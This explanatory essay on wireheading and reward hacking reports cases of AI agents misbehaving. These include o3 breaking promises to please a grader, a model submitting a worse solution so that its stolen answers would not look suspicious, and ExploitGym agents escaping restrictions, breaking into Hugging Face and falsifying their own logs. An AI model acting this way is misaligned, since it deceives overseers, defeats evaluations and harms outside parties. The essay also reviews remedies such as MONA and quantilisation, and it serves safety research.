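Goodhart failures include a model's faking tests out of habit after training has ended and nobody is rewarding it. The model is like an employee who still clips a pedometer to the dog months after a bonus scheme for step counts has closed. The employee gains nothing now, but picked up the habit because it earned bonuses, and the step count is still wrong.

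Whether the model itself is optimising the score matters more for predicting what it will do next. A model that has only learned one way to cheat may stop cheating under an unfamiliar grader, but one that is optimising the score has an incentive to study the new grader and find another way round it.

### Do models reason about their graders?

Some models now have beliefs about graders, and those beliefs can change what the models do. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) predicted something like this in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*. They argued that models which understood their own training could behave well most of the time and exploit flaws in their rewards only when they expected to get away with it, which they called *situationally-aware reward hacking*.

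It is hard to test whether a model follows its grader or its developers, because both kinds of model behave the same way if the grader rewards what the developers want. Telling the model that the grader and the developers disagree doesn't work well, because the model may recognise the test. In one example, a model said it should side with users because graders would reward that.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) instead changed the models' beliefs, by training two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other said that the grader rewards honesty while the leadership prefers finishing the task. They then gave both copies the same programming task, which the model could finish only by breaking a promise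 to its supervisor to be honest.

They tried this on two versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in reinforcement learning and without safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

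The later version was influenced far more by the grader's apparent preferences. In coding tests where the invented documents described style preferences, such as which quotation marks to use, later versions also tended to favor the grader's preferences more. The versions differed much less when the documents described a conflict between two parties other than the grader. So the later versions weren't just more likely to follow anything they had read.

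Training on reward hacking had a similar effect. A version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, shifted its behaviour towards the grader's supposed preference by an average of 33 percentage points. After training that rewarded cheating on tests, the shift was 86 points. This helps answer the earlier question about gaming and tampering, because it shows that practice at gaming can make a model more responsive to the grader in general, which gives the model more reason to tamper if it gets the chance. But the experiment gave the model no chance to tamper with the grader, only to please it through actions such as breaking a promise.

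This evidence counts against the strongest reading of Turner's view, because o3's beliefs about the grader affected its choices. But it doesn't show that o3 valued approval for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues say their measure can't distinguish a model that does from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal.

A model's written reasoning isn't enough to show whether it is seeking reward. In tests aimed at reward-seeking, the two versions of o3 mentioned graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%, so at least some of those actions came without any mention of a grader. A model that writes "reward" may also only mean doing well.

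Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos that is close to what Ngo and colleagues had in mind. The model obtained the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Using stolen answers is gaming, since the scoring still works as designed. But the model also gave up part of its score to avoid detection, which an agent maximizing only its immediate score would not do.

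### Hundreds of agents and an imaginary scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents spent days trying to deceive a scorer they had misunderstood. OpenAI was testing their hacking skills with ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must use a particular security flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and, for these tasks, without internet access. They got around both restrictions, and many broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

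Many of the tasks were probably impossible. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Unable to succeed honestly, the agents looked for ways to cheat, as Wu and Tang's much smaller models had done.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 transcripts. Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without using the security flaw. This is gaming, because the flag is supposed to prove that an agent can carry out a particular attack.

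But the agents had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts to check how they had obtained the flag. So they tried to replace the target programs with easier ones, interfere with the grading, and falsify the record of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained some falsified records, though all the cases the investigators found were small trials of the technique. In those cases, the agents said they wanted to fool the automated scorer, not people.

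The two published accounts differ somewhat on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says a primary cause was that agents tried to look up solutions online. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, since many already believed that their tasks were impossible. The difference affects how to classify the case, because copying a solution is gaming, while studying a scorer to feed it false records is preparation for tampering. Wijk and colleagues had far more text than they could read, and they warn that the AI agents they used to analyse it made mistakes. But OpenAI also says that reasoning about the grader kept many agents going after they had the correct flag.

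OpenAI's actual scorer never read the transcripts. The agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they already had, and OpenAI says that none of their further effort improved their score. The gaming was therefore enough to defeat the real measure, and the tampering targeted a measure that the agents wrongly believed existed. If wireheading requires getting a high score by acting on what produces it, this was a failed attempt at wireheading.

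The incident is better evidence than the training experiments that models themselves can optimise a score. The agents planned around a particular scorer during an evaluation, and kept planning when it earned them nothing. Training may have given them this tendency, but it can't have rewarded these particular schemes for beating the scorer, which wasn't part of training.

Even so, they weren't simply maximising their own scores. Some ran experiments likely to ruin their own attempts, to learn something that would help the other agents cheat. Some refused to take part because they thought the attack was wrong.

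Even when testers catch a model cheating, they may not be able to tell how capable it is. METR is an organisation that measures how long AI models can work on their own. According to Fortune (2026), one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to cheat so often in METR's tests that METR couldn't confidently say how capable it was.

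## Do the same remedies work for both?

Some remedies stop an agent from tampering with its reward but do nothing about a badly chosen goal. Others make both problems less likely without eliminating either. None of the main proposals prevents every kind of wireheading, and one of the best understood proposals can make a badly chosen goal harder to correct.

Armstrong's readers disagreed about whether to expect this. Under Armstrong's post about the inspector and the button, a commenter called Dagon wrote that "wirehead" is just shorthand for a measure diverging from a goal, which is Goodhart's law. Under Armstrong's later post defining wireheading, a reader asked why anyone would separate it from other reward hacking, since the mitigations are the same. The reader named a reward function that matches people's real goals, or several functions with diminishing returns, so that exploiting any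 one of them soon gains the agent little. Someone replied in one line that different failures might need different mitigations.

Neither of the reader's mitigations does much about an agent that cuts the wire from its reward function. Improving the function doesn't help, because in the earlier example it already matched the goal perfectly and the agent cut the wire anyway. Using several functions can make it less worthwhile to exploit just one. Suppose an agent has 100 hours to divide among four measures, and each gives a reward equal to the square root of the hours spent on it. Spending all the time on one measure earns 10, while dividing it equally earns 20. But an agent that can write to the counters can set all four to their maximum without spending the hours.

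Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, reviewed Armstrong's definition in the Alignment Newsletter. He said he would be surprised if a solution to all of wireheading didn't also solve specification gaming, because he saw no feature distinguishing the two that a solution could use. He accepted that particular kinds of wireheading, such as reward tampering, could have their own solutions, but he didn't expect those kinds to be the major sources of AI risk.

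Demski and Garrabrant sound much more optimistic in MIRI's *Robust Delegation*. They write that a reinforcement learner keeps working against people's attempts to stop it from wireheading, but that when people switch to a different kind of agent, "the problem vanishes". That still leaves the problem of specifying the agent's utility function.

### Scoring plans with the present function

Daniel Dewey called the different kind of agent an *observation-utility maximiser*. Suppose an agent is considering replacing its reward function with one that always returns 1. Honest work would lead to a world that its present function scores at 0.8 a step. After the replacement, the agent would stop working, and its present function would score the resulting world at only 0.1.

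A reinforcement learner and an observation-utility agent can both foresee all of this, but they use the forecast differently:

1. The reinforcement learner asks what reward it will receive. After the replacement it will receive 1 a step, which beats 0.8, so it goes ahead.
2. The observation-utility agent runs the forecast through the function it has now. The result is 0.1, which is worse than 0.8, so it rejects the plan.

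Nobody has had to forbid or penalize the replacement. The "realistic" chess agent described earlier leaves its utility function unchanged for the same reason.

Everitt and colleagues (2021) call the general principle *current-RF optimisation*, where RF stands for reward function. They trace it to Schmidhuber, who encountered the problem in 2007 while designing programs that could rewrite any part of their own code. R(s, θ) is the reward that function θ assigns to state s. At step k, an ordinary agent maximises the sum of R(sₜ, θₜ) over future steps t. The modified agent maximises the sum of R(sₜ, θₖ), so it evaluates every future state with the reward function in force when it makes its choice.

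Hibbard thinks he avoids drugs in much the same way. He predicts from his model of the world that if he became a methamphetamine addict, he would stop valuing his health and relationships, and he values them now.

One commenter on *Clarifying wireheading terminology* used this remedy to decide what counts as wireheading. The commenter thought three entries on the post's list belong together because an agent that judged plans by its current values would reject all three. The three don't include the first entry, specification gaming.

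### A wrong goal, well protected

An agent that judges plans by its present function will protect that function even if it is wrong. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the starting function pays for rocks and penalises diamonds until a visit to the user corrects it. With one diamond and two rocks again, the plans look like this:

| Plan | Score by the function in force afterwards | Score by the starting function | Reward the users intended |
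|---|---|---|---|
| Visit the user, deliver the diamond | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Avoid the user, deliver both rocks | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Set both settings to +1, deliver everything | 3 | 1 | −1 |

An ordinary reinforcement learner picks the last plan. A second agent judges plans by its starting reward function and foresees that a correction would change its later behaviour, so it walks around the user and delivers the rocks. This agent never changes a setting, but it leaves the users worse off than the ordinary learner, which changes one.

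Everitt and colleagues describe a variant that avoids this. At each step, the agent plans as if it will keep following its current function, regardless of any later changes to it. It then has no reason to avoid the user or seek them out, and if its route happens to pass the user, the correction takes effect. The drawback is that the agent won't protect its function from accidents either. By the time it receives a new goal, it may also have put itself in a position where it can't achieve that goal.

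These results assume, among other things, that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If people can inspect the function, the agent may still have a reason to rewrite it, such as convincing them that it will cooperate.

Somebody also has to write the utility function, and Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, call this the main drawback of agents that maximise utility instead of reward. A goal like making humans happy is hard to write down, and harder still if the function's input has to be the agent's internal representation of the world and nobody can interpret it. Rewards are much easier to use, since people only have to give more reward when they are more satisfied.

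Their attempt to get both advantages starts with an agent that treats rewards as evidence about an unknown utility function. This alone doesn't prevent wireheading. If the agent takes every reward at face value, it concludes from a reward of 1 that the current state is worth 1, so it still gains by rigging its sensor to report 1.

Everitt and Hutter have the agent predict how likely each reward is in two ways, once from what it expects to observe after an action and once from its beliefs about the utility function alone. They allow only actions for which the two predictions agree. Suppose a chess agent has no idea which positions are winning, and the possible rewards are −1, 0 and 1. Based on its beliefs about utility, a reward of 1 has a probability of one in three. If it rigs its sensor, it is almost certain to observe a 1. The predictions disagree, so the agent can't choose to rig the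 sensor.

This is about as pure a remedy for wireheading as anyone has proposed, and it wouldn't help with a referee who misunderstands chess. The rewards would then follow the referee's mistaken rules, both predictions could agree, and the agent would learn to win the wrong game. (Everitt and Hutter also leave open how to give the agent starting beliefs that make the predictions agree whenever its sensor is working.)

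### Fooled senses and manipulated people

Demski and Garrabrant's word "vanishes" is too strong if wireheading includes tampering with the agent's senses. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent had no reward signal to take over, but it still used the delusion box to fool itself.

In principle, a carefully designed reward function can prevent this. Everitt and colleagues point out that a function that takes the agent's whole history of actions and observations as input can withhold reward from any history that includes tampering. But their proof that such a function exists uses one that rewards only a single exact policy. In their grid with the fake diamonds, that policy is to take one step up and one to the right, then stop. A designer would have to know this policy already to write the function, and so could program the two steps directly.

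Hibbard proposes rewarding the agent for what it believes about the world rather than what it observes. An agent that tapes pictures of diamonds over its camera still knows where the real diamonds are, so the pictures bring it no reward. It might corrupt its beliefs instead, but the earlier trick also works here, because the agent can judge future beliefs with its current predictive model.

This requires an accurate model of the world. Hibbard replies that an agent without one has more pressing problems. For example, if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. That seems right, but the reward function also has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. Everitt and colleagues note that the agent may otherwise be able to game the function by getting into a belief state that the function misinterprets. The remedy would then have stopped the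 tampering but left a gaming problem.

Manipulating people is harder to rule out. An agent that tries to satisfy human preferences, and judges every plan by that aim, might still give people the drug that makes them want nothing else. One response is to have the agent pursue the reward function that people would have chosen if the agent had followed some fixed, safe policy. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the safe policy might be to go to the user and stay there. The agent works out that the user would then have set the function to reward diamonds, so it collects diamonds. Drugging the user wouldn't change what the user would have chosen under the safe policy, so the agent gains nothing by it.

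The agent may still have an incentive to learn more about what the user would have said, and Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent with a strong incentive to learn someone's preferences might interrogate them by force. The agent may also ignore a genuine correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy.

### Feedback from somewhere else

Another approach changes where the agent gets its information. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the feedback about a state comes from that state, so a corrupt state can produce feedback that makes it look good. MIRI's *Robust Delegation* describes *decoupled* feedback, where the agent learns about one state while it is in another.

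The house robot with the faulty shower shows why this helps. It couldn't tell whether the shower or the cakes gave the false reward, so the best it could do was guarantee a shortfall of no more than 0.45. Suppose the robot can ask its owner about both activities while in the hall, where its sensor works. If the owner rates showers at 0 and cakes at 0.9, the robot can tell that the shower gives the false reward, and the shortfall disappears.

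Decoupling helps with errors that depend on where the agent is when it gets the feedback, whether or not those errors are tampering. A false reward in the shower is equally easy to catch from the hall whether it comes from a short circuit or a forgotten line in the shower's own reward rule. But if the owner wrongly believes that a robot in the shower is working, the feedback will be wrong in the same way in both places.

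The self-grading experiments include a simple test of a related idea. In one set-up, models graded their own summaries, but an outside score set the reward. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* concludes that separating the grades from the reward removes the immediate incentive to wirehead at the scale of the models tested. It also warns that a model that understands its situation might inflate its grades for other reasons, such as to influence whether its developers deploy it.

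### Optimising less hard

A designer can use *quantilisation* without knowing what has gone wrong with a proxy. The designer starts with a trusted way of generating options, such as imitating what people usually do. The agent ranks those options by the proxy U, keeps the top fraction f, and picks one at random.

To derive the guarantee, let c be the average amount by which U overstates the true value V across the trusted options. At worst, all of the overstatement is in the top fraction f of options, where it then averages c/f. The expected overstatement of the agent's choice is therefore at most c/f. A designer willing to accept an expected overstatement of r can set f to c/r.

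This works fairly well on the earlier list of 1,001 plans, one of which tampers with the measurement and has a U of 10 and a V of 0. If the agent trusts all the plans equally and keeps the top 1%, it keeps the tampering plan and the nine honest plans with the highest U. Those nine have an average V of about 1.9. The agent has a one in ten chance of tampering, so its expected V is 0.9 × 1.9, or about 1.7.

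| Share of plans kept | Number of plans kept | Chance of tampering | Expected V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 1% | 1.23 |
| 2% | 20 | 5% | 1.63 |
| 1% | 10 | 10% | 1.70 |
| 0.5% | 5 | 20% | 1.65 |
| Only the highest | 1 | 100% | 0 |

The tampering plan overstates V by 10, which adds about 0.01 to the average overstatement over all 1,001 plans. Keeping only the top 1% can multiply that by at most a hundred, to 1. It reaches that limit here because the agent has a one in ten chance of choosing the tampering plan.

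The same calculation would apply if the bad plan filled the atmosphere with carbon dioxide and left every barometer alone. Quantilisation therefore supports the claim a reader made to Armstrong that the mitigations are the same. But it only makes bad plans unlikely, and one chance in ten is far too high if the tampering plan includes locking the engineers out of the building. If the trusted list had contained ten tampering plans instead of one, they would have filled the top 1% and the expected V would have been 0.

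*Robust Delegation* raises similar concerns. It leaves open where trusted distributions would come from and how to estimate c. A designer can also make the results look better by lowering f, until the system suddenly fails. And a quantilising agent has no special reason to build successors that quantilise.

### Short-sighted training

Shah later helped develop *MONA*, or "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025). The method targets *multi-step* reward hacking, in which at least two actions are needed together to get the undeserved reward, whether it involves gaming or tampering.

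Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action partly for the rewards that come later. MONA trains each action only on its immediate reward plus an approval score, which is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer must not base this score on what happened next. An action that sets up a later hack therefore gains nothing from the hack's success, and it earns approval only if the overseer thinks it looks like a good idea. The overseer doesn't have to recognise the hack for this to work.

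Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings. In the first, a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but very easy, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, it earned less reward, but its code did much better on a separate set of good tests.

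In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers rigged the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model learned to hide the nationality in its tone. For a Welsh teacher, it described expenses that nearly equalled her income as a very low debt ratio. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", it wrote that the same figures needed "careful consideration". The MONA model's decisions were about as good as possible without knowing the nationality.

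The third setting is sensor tampering. An agent on a small grid earns 1 for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 for each step it takes. A camera watches the hole and ends the game when it sees a box go in. An agent that blocks the camera can push in a second box. If the honest route takes 10 steps and the dishonest one takes 30, the agent earns 0.9 for the first and 1.7 for the second, so an agent that plans far enough ahead blocks the camera. Under MONA, moving a box in front of the camera immediately loses the agent 0.01 and earns it no approval, so it pushes in one box without blocking the camera.

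Blocking the camera is clearly tampering. Writing easy tests is less clearly so, because the model had permission to write the tests. MONA prevented both, along with the hidden nationalities, because each took more than one step.

For the same reason, it can't prevent one-step hacks, whether or not they are wireheading. In the programming task, a model could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. An agent that can overwrite its reward counter in a single action would still gain by doing so. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control its later rewards, but it still has an incentive to control the present one, for example by misleading the person who gives approval.

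The approval must also be independent of outcomes. In one version of the loan task, the researchers scored each rewritten application by giving it to a frozen copy of the decision-maker and checking the result. This resembles decoupled feedback, because the model in training no longer makes the decision that sets its reward. But the model learned to influence the frozen copy through the tone of its summaries, and nationality affected the decisions again.

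MONA also limits what an agent can learn. A MONA agent would struggle to learn anything like AlphaGo's Move 37, which looked like a blunder to experts at the time. Farquhar and colleagues thought the method was probably unnecessary for the systems of January 2025 and recommended better monitoring first. MONA might not have prevented the schemes that OpenAI's agents devised against their scorer in July 2026, because it removes only the incentive that comes from training. A model may still pursue multi-step hacks that its training never rewarded.

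The camera experiment was an easy test for MONA because the approval came from a policy already known to behave well. Adding noise to the approval made the agent less reliable, though a somewhat longer planning horizon could compensate. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the ideal overseer with learned ones. In data released with the original work, a neural network blocked the camera in 91.5% of cases after ordinary training and in none after MONA, when it behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. With Heath's best learned overseer, there was also no hacking, but the agent behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

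The absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that seldom delivers even one box has had little opportunity to cheat with two. The training runs also lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original. The learned overseer subtracted its estimated chance of hacking from its estimated chance of good behaviour, so it had to learn what hacking looks like, which MONA was meant to make unnecessary.

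### What to do depends on the diagnosis

One proposed remedy makes sense only for agents that want the score itself. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* considers an AI that wants things like reward and approval and sometimes undermines its developers' control to get them. If the developers punish what they catch, they may select for an AI that is better at not getting caught. The proposed alternative is to give the AI what it wants. This is easy if it wants a high number in a counter, but nobody could safely satisfy an AI that wanted to fill the atmosphere with carbon dioxide. However, an AI that gets its reward whatever it does has less reason to work for it.

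Shah's prediction has held up well so far. Scoring plans with the present function deals with one kind of wireheading, as he had allowed. Dealing with every kind is much harder because, under Armstrong's definition, a person can be the measurement channel. To stop an agent from manipulating people, designers need to say which ways of influencing them are legitimate, and that brings designers back towards specifying what people value.

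Armstrong can therefore be right that all wireheading is a Goodhart failure even though the reader was wrong about the mitigations. If an agent is seizing its reward signal, a better reward function won't help until the agent judges its plans by that function. Designers need to be able to change a reward function that is wrong. If they mistake a wrong goal for tampering and make the agent guard its reward function, they may get the agent that walks around the user and delivers the rocks.
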